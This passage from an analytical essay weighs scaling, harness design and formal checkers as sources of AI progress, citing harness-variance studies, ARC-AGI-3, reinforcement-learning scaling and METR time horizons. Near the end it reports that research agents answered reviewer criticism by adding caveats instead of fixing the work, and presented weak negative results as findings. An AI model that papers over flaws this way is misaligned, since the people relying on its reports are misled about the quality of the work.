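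The papers contain two arguments, one based on Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, and one based on equations for objects called monopoles. The Lean proof covers the monopole route and proves that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that a separate public build accepted the central theorem, and that the papers also claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, says that even the monopole argument in Lean differs from the one in the accompanying papers. The separate build matters because, according to the same report, OpenAI hadn't run Lean when it added the files to its public collection.

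Kim Morrison, a mathematician who now writes about Lean, helped develop the ideas behind the other argument. In a post the next day, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted that the model used those ideas but points out that this argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to write one and invites readers to have their own AIs work on the missing pieces.

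## Software and interactive tasks: the model or the program around it

Few subjects have a checker as strict as Lean. A coding agent relies on software tests, which can miss mistakes, and an agent in an unfamiliar game may see only how the game responds to each move. The harness must do more in these settings, so they are a natural place to look for gains that didn't come from scale. In April 2026, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was such a gain, writing that it is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not "because of scaling."

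### What the leaked code shows

Marcus bases this on Claude Code's leaked source code. He describes a central file, print.ts, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points where the program can take different paths, and conditions nested 12 deep, all inside a deterministic loop. He thinks Anthropic used fixed rules there because language models are too erratic for pattern matching that has to be right. He calls the symbolic code a mess but says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised the approach instantly.

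The file shows that Claude Code, like any harness, contains a lot of conventional programming, but it doesn't show how much that programming contributes. One branch might stop the agent from destroying a file and another might choose the wording of an error message, and both count towards the 486.

Testing the claim would take several comparisons. Running one Claude model in Claude Code and in a bare harness would measure how much Claude Code adds. To measure how much newer models add, old and new models could be run in the same version of Claude Code. To isolate the effect of the symbolic rules, Anthropic would have to remove them and let the model make the decisions they now determine, while still allowing it to run code. A further test would remove the model's ability to run code.

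Results from the first comparison are mixed. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2 (the benchmark's reference harness) and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

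There is also good evidence that the models themselves have improved. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass hidden tests. Guo and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python, solved 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Some newer runs also allowed more reasoning, but a program that small leaves little room for hidden symbolic machinery. This counts against Marcus's claim that symbolic code explains the progress, but it doesn't prove that scale does, because training with tools also improves models.

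### How to divide a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out a way to separate the two. They run every model in every harness several times and split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is the gap between a model's average score across all harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the gap between a harness's average score across all models and the overall average. The interaction is the part of a pair's score that remains after accounting for the overall average and these two effects, as when a model does unusually badly in one harness.

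Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open models in three harnesses on the remaining 642. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
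| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 94.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

Inkling is 5.4 points below the overall average and Pi is 1.7 below, so we would expect Inkling to score 86.8% in Pi. It scored 84.1%, which makes the interaction −2.7 points. Some of that difference may be chance, because each pair had only one counted attempt per task. To find how much each effect contributes, we square every effect and sum the squares over the nine pairs. The model accounts for 80% of the total, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

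Dan and colleagues report much smaller figures, 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the harness, because theirs are shares of the variation in whether each attempt succeeded. Differences between tasks explain 32% of that variation, and 65% is variation between attempts that none of these factors explains. The model, the harness and their interaction account for the remaining 3.3%, and the model's share of that is again 80%. The 0.3% figure is therefore weaker evidence against harnesses than it seems.

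The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. All three models had roughly twice the odds of success if they ran tests after their last edit, whichever harness they used. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a tool's value depends on how well the model uses it.

### Evidence that the model matters more

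In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) applied a similar method to public leaderboards. In 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in agents' ability, the harness for 38%, and the particular combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a company runs its own model only in its own harness, nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

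Bulut therefore removed runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs were left. In the 35 remaining runs, the model's share was 81%, the harness's 14% and the pair's 5%. With so few runs, the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data because many of its models appear in several harnesses. In its 143 runs, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%, and the harness's share was probably between 4% and 14%.

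A share of 8% can still matter to someone using the system. Suppose an average agent has a 50% chance of completing a task. By Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench, a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise that chance to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%.

Bulut also tried to predict the scores of runs left out of the analysis. On SWE-bench, when the model and harness had each appeared in other runs but never together, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average score of the model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the harness didn't help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness reduced the error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

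These data are observational, because teams choose which models to put in which harnesses. A team with a strong model may also build a better harness for it, which would make it harder to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

### Evidence that the harness matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, running each pair twice:

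| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The improved harness selected relevant material for the model's input, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state. Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within the same harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

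We can now put the studies on the same scale, leaving out differences between tasks and unexplained variation between attempts:

| Data | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, 35 well-connected runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, nine pairs | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, nine pairs | 3% | 88% | 9% |

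The results differ so much largely because the researchers compared different things. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be different, which leaves more of the difference in scores to the harness. They say their result isn't universal. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover October 2023 to September 2026, and the runs solved anywhere from 0.4% to 79.2% of the problems. With models that far apart, the model is bound to explain a large share of the difference.

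Someone choosing between this month's leading models is in much the same position as Zhang, Xu and colleagues, and may gain more by improving the harness than by switching models. A forecaster comparing 2026 with 2029 is closer to Bulut's position, since models may change a great deal in three years. Harnesses will change too, and neither data set includes those of 2029.

None of these studies removes tools entirely. Even mini-swe-agent, the simplest harness in the test by Dan and colleagues, lets the model run shell commands, so it can run tests and write programs. The 9% harness share measures the effect of choosing among three ways of giving a model those abilities. It doesn't measure how the model would do without them, so it can't refute Marcus's broader claim that models need symbolic tools.

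WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, comes closer to that comparison. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% in a baseline they call "model only" and at 19.2% to 54.6% in various harnesses. Even the baseline needs some program to show the model a page and carry out its clicks. The best harness quadrupled the score, but the systems also differed in how much they searched, so the gain can't be credited to tools alone.

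### What a large harness effect means

Changing only the harness has also produced large differences in scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. In *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax M3 solved 30.6% of 45 SWE-bench problems in OpenAI's Codex harness and 62.8% in OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36.1% and 32.2%, so it beat MiniMax M3 in Codex but trailed it in OpenCode. On a test of long planning tasks, MiniMax M3 did better in Codex, scoring 87.0% compared with 21.0% in OpenCode.

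*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses and ten models on 274 office, programming and similar tasks. For nine of the models, scores differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble using tools in the form some harnesses offered them.

If a model scores 65% in one harness and 26% in another because it can't work the second one's tools, the second harness is mostly hindering the model, and the gap isn't a gain from symbolic reasoning. Wang and colleagues found something similar on medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variation, but harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in scores on questions that agents in every harness had answered.

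Adding more conventional software around the model doesn't always help either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. Counting lines or branches, as Marcus does, is therefore a poor way to judge a harness's quality.

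### Do better models depend less on the harness?

If harnesses mostly make up for weaknesses in models, their effects should shrink as models improve. The figures that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified seem to show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, a gap of 20 points, while the scores listed together for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

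Most of this shrinkage disappears on closer inspection. The 33.6% result is dated June 2024, four months before the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet described in the table's notes, so it probably comes from an older model. Without it, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points. The Opus row also combines two models, Opus 4 for the 73.2% result and Opus 4.5 for the other open-harness results. For Opus 4.5 alone, the two open harnesses differ by 0.8 points, but Anthropic's own setup scored 80.9%, which widens the range to 4.1 points. These figures provide little evidence that the harness matters less for newer models.

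Terminal-Bench 2.0 doesn't show a decline:

| Model | Lowest harness score | Highest harness score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 |

The gaps stayed large even as the models improved. In the Terminus 2 harness, scores rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

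Yao and colleagues offer the best evidence that differences between harnesses shrink as models improve. In their tests, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. But those scores give credit for partly finished work, and the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. One explanation is that a strong model gets most of a task right in any harness, but finishing every part still depends on whether the harness keeps the remaining requirements visible to the model. A user who needs the whole task done would still have good reason to choose the harness carefully.

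### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, puts an agent in small puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to experiment, work out what its actions do, and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%.

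In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what the adaptation does. In July, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

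OpenAI changed both. Its version kept the reasoning from one action to the next and, when the history grew too long, replaced older material with a summary, a technique called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with these settings, so the adapted harness also matched the model's training.

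The effect was larger for the next model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, and even the lowest setting beat the standard harness's best result by 34 points. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort. Keeping earlier work seems to have lowered the cost because the model didn't have to redo it repeatedly.

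The adapted harness gave the model no solver or interpreter. It preserved information that the model had produced itself, so the result is strong evidence for the value of the harness but not for exact symbolic reasoning. The model also matters a great deal. Scores with the standard harness, which provided no code tools either, rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. A rise of that size is hard to explain without a better model, including one trained to keep better notes.

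Marcus draws a different conclusion from the same games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it in its notes to record the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned actions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic models of a world, though he says the key question is how robust the ability is. The notes support his view that explicit symbols help with this kind of problem. They fit poorly with the stronger claim that developers must build symbols into the system, because the model devised the notation itself.

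### Keeping the problem in an interpreter

A model can also keep its notes and data in a running program. In a design called a recursive language model, the harness stores a long input as a variable in an interpreter instead of placing it all in the model's input. The model receives the question and writes code to search the text, print a few passages, or call a language model on one piece. For example, to find when a patient's dose changed, it could search the records of a hundred medical visits for the drug's name and read only the lines that mention it. The interpreter keeps the full record unchanged, so the model can go back to it if the first search misses something.

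A system called the Duck applied a similar idea to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's announcement of its first milestone prize (2026) describes it as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The harness stores the game state as Python variables in an interpreter that stays open between moves, so the model can query the board with code instead of rereading it as text.

Tufa Labs won the June milestone prize with its system, the Duck. It then won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), although its final system may have differed from the Duck.

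*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out, and scripts worth reusing. The files remained available when the model's input filled up and the harness started a new one. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card without internet access.

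This is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but the games may not have been the same, and Astra couldn't run code. Frieder also used reinforcement learning in one selected entry and made many changes to run the model faster. He credits the combination of design, training and inference choices, so we can't say how many points came from the files.

Storing information outside the model doesn't guarantee that the model will find it. In one of the medical tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent had to answer each question from 70 to 100 recorded conversations with a patient. These were too long to fit in its input, so the harness kept them as files for the agent to search. With the model Gemma4-26B, the agent answered 49% of the questions correctly in a harness called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. The model and the files were the same, so the difference came from how each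 harness let the model search the files, kept what it found and determined when to stop.

When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

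## How far each route can be extended in the next few years

Developers can keep scaling only while they can find more chips, data, electricity and money, and while each increase adds enough ability to justify its cost. Formal tools work only where somebody can state exactly what counts as success. Reinforcement learning has both limits, because using more computation there also requires more problems whose answers a program can check.

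### Why GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI raised training computation about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. From late 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more effective for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

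OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes more experiments and more computation for each attempt, good training problems were scarce, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. The saving applied only to the final run, and OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and training was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

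Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs. By one estimate, post-training computation could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pretraining computation, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any large increase after that would substantially raise total computation. Epoch AI said that shortages of text or practice environments might limit scaling.

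Developers rarely disclose how much computation goes into each stage of training, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether GPT-6 or the other leading models of 2026 went back to the old trend. The models' scores don't show this either, because a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning and better methods would all raise them. It is also unclear which computation to count. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total arguably should include some of the computation that went into the large one.

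### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models to estimate the returns to additional computation. One chart shows o1's accuracy on the AIME competition as computation for reinforcement learning rises about 100-fold, and another shows its accuracy as computation at inference rises by about the same factor.

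With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. A gain of 60 points therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute but 3.6 in reinforcement learning compute, which Ord rounds up to four, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 supports the rounding, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points each.

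Ord then compares this with pretraining. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute, which is the size of the jump from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, matching that jump takes six steps, or a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This figure is very sensitive to the slopes. If reinforcement learning gains 16.5 points per tenfold step instead of 15, the required increase falls to a little under 300,000 times.

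At first, reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little extra computation because it started so small. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in it adds to total training computation.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total training computation rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord read a chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch as showing that the company had reached the 100% row by July 2025. He thought the other leading developers were close behind, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold step left. After that, he expected progress from computation to come mostly from inference, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

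The evidence for these slopes is narrow. They come from one company's charts for one kind of test, and the charts had no numbers on the computation axis. The slopes also describe the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better method could change them.

Evidence from the months before Ord wrote supported his view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring a sudden leap in performance on software tasks. He found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

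The evidence since then is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that this was growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

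METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found no slowdown and no strong diminishing returns. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

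Ord's slopes could still be right. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research, which could improve the algorithms without changing how much a given method gains from more chips. Developers have also spent heavily on inference, as Ord expected. A forecaster should keep Ord's warning about cost but not assume that progress will slow when cheap reinforcement learning runs out.

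### Data, power and money

The forecast that the largest models' computation could grow 125-fold by 2030 implies 18- to 37-fold growth over three years, depending on whether the full increase takes five years or four. On a logarithmic scale, that is 60% to 80% of a GPT generation. If pretraining and reinforcement learning started with equal shares of computation, and a developer put all the growth into reinforcement learning, Ord's rate would give only a quarter to a third of a generation.

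Putting it all into pretraining would take four to six times as much text, by the scaling law given earlier. Developers can generate some of that text with models. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be marked reliably, and these are scarce, so the supply of data depends on how many checkers are available.

Bengio and colleagues name energy and data as bottlenecks that could slow or halt progress before 2030. Ord calculates that a training run a million times as large as Grok 4's would use five years of the world's electricity. By that arithmetic, Grok 4's own training used under three minutes' worth, and a run 37 times as large would use about an hour and a half's worth. The world can produce that much electricity, but it is difficult to deliver it to a few sites within a few months.

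Investors were still willing to pay in late 2026, when Anthropic had a very successful stock-market flotation. Running costs have also become large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or over half a million dollars in a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A laboratory may think that worthwhile for its own research, but few other employers would pay it for ordinary office work. Money will therefore limit inference compute sooner where the work is less valuable.

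### When the specification costs more than the work

A formal tool needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as success. Mathematics is the best case because a conjecture is already a precise statement of what must be proved, and writing it in Lean usually takes far less work than proving it.

Simple software can come close to being fully specified. A specification for sorting a list has two conditions: the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the same items as the input. Anyone who forgets the second condition will accept a program that always returns an empty list.

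Suppose a manager wants a two-page memo on whether to open a shop in Leeds. Before a program could check it, somebody would have to decide which evidence counts, how to weigh rent against likely sales, and what would make the recommendation wrong, which is most of the thinking the manager wanted from the memo.

The time spent building a checker matters less when people can reuse it. A checker that takes s hours to build saves time only if s is less than n × w, where n is the number of times the job comes up and w is the hours it takes by hand. This assumes that using the model takes no time. A ten-hour checker for a two-hour job therefore has to be used more than five times. A checker for a payroll system easily meets this condition, unlike one for the memo about Leeds.

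Some work also consists of choosing the goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can't find its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question by trying to raise a score. The same is true in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof but can't identify which theorem is worth proving.

### Cheaper ways to check

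Supporters of formal tools can reply that most useful checking needs much less than a full specification. Programmers write tests anyway, and each test needs only one input and its expected result. Tests helped coding agents a great deal long before anyone had complete specifications. But some wrong programs still pass, especially when developers run many attempts on hard tasks.

With a simulator, no one has to write down the right action in advance, because an agent can try things in a game or a working copy of a website and see what happens. This works where the rules are known or easy to copy. To simulate a new drug in a patient, though, researchers would first need to know much of what a clinical trial is meant to find out.

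Models can also do the grading, but when METR had them score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Human graders are also unreliable in some fields. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

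Grading a plan takes fewer resources than grading its results, but the grades can mislead. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the human projects higher. Training a model on the first set of ratings would have rewarded it for ideas that led to lower-rated projects.

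The most promising reply is that models will make specifications easier to write. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, and a model could similarly draft tests or constraints for ordinary work, asking the user about unclear points. The user would still have to confirm that the draft says what they want, but reading a specification is usually quicker than writing one. This could make formal tools practical for many more jobs, especially recurring ones. It would help less when users can't say what they want until they see it.

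### What METR's time horizons measure

METR gives people and models the same tasks, most of which involve software, and measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It then fits a curve for the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

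These numbers are rough for several reasons:

- When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take over eight hours. As METR (2026) explains, the rest were estimates.
- The range of uncertainty is very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
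- Equal multiples aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 were nearly as hard as each other for models, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

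If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14 working years by November 2029. Nobody could confirm that by METR's present method, because people would have to do tasks of that length. Even 50 tasks of 32 hours, each done by two people, take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. The effort of checking therefore limits both what evaluators can measure and what developers can train.

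The November report also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can meet METR's standard without being worth using. Models seem to be improving at such work, but nobody has a scale that would show how fast.

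A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gave models no external tools, though it had little early data for that test. We would expect both results if recent gains depend on training with automatic checks.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own figures come from work that its researchers wanted done, not from tasks that an evaluator built to be easy to score. In October 2026, its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

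| Type of research task | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours METR reports. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary work involves many obstacles that benchmarks leave out.

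Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time and says that extrapolations from METR's data give 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. But METR's measurements reach only 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter, so 26.7 hours seems much too high. Naam's criticism applies more to the extrapolation than to what METR measured. His better point is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark, and those tend to be tidier than real work.

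In OpenAI's figures, agents don't always do better at work that is easier to check. A program can test code that serves models, for example for correct output and speed, yet agents failed at this work three times out of four. The code has to fit into a large existing system, and passing a few tests may be a small part of the job. Monitoring a training run may need less initiative, since the agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong. So a checker may be necessary for fast progress in some kinds of work, but not sufficient.

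In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is roughly what we would expect if the specification argument is right, although a cautious company might leave those decisions to people even if models could make them well.

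### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when nobody supplies the specification. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

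The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Promising hypotheses failed when the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets, and the papers presented those weak negative results as findings.

More computation wouldn't have helped these agents, because they stopped with over half their model budget unspent. Better grading wouldn't have been enough either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. GPT-4 had a similar weakness on the disguised Blocks World puzzles.

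This small study covers two papers, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness failed in nearly all the same ways, so a faulty harness is an unlikely explanation. Stronger models have come out since.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite these results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to support their view that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study, so it isn't independent support. The evidence that a gap exists is good, since METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's internal figures point the same way. The evidence that it is growing is weaker, because models are improving on both kinds of work and nobody can measure how much the gap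 is widening without a common scale.

### Which limit comes first

Money and computing power should be the first limits on progress in formal mathematics. Precisely stated problems are plentiful, and published costs already range from thousands of dollars to millions. We can be fairly confident of this up to 2029, although choosing good problems and understanding the proofs may become harder than finding the proofs.

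In software, incomplete requirements and tests are more likely to be the first limit, since developers can already buy more attempts. Models that write good tests could quickly ease this limit, so this forecast warrants moderate confidence.

Building a checker is rarely worthwhile for one-off office work, so gains there will have to come from models that are more reliable in general and from harnesses that give them the right information. Where results take months to arrive, as in a clinical trial, the wait limits progress, and neither more chips nor an exact program removes it.

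Models' judgement limited their open-ended research in mid-2026, and developers had no cheap way to reward better judgement in training. It is much harder to say whether this will still be true in 2029. If the habits a model learns from checked mathematics and code carry over to problems without a checker, more reinforcement learning on checkable problems will also improve its work on those problems. If not, somebody will have to pay experts to grade that work. Repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues every few months, with new models and new unpublished papers, would be one of the more direct ways to find out.

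## What each side predicted and what happened

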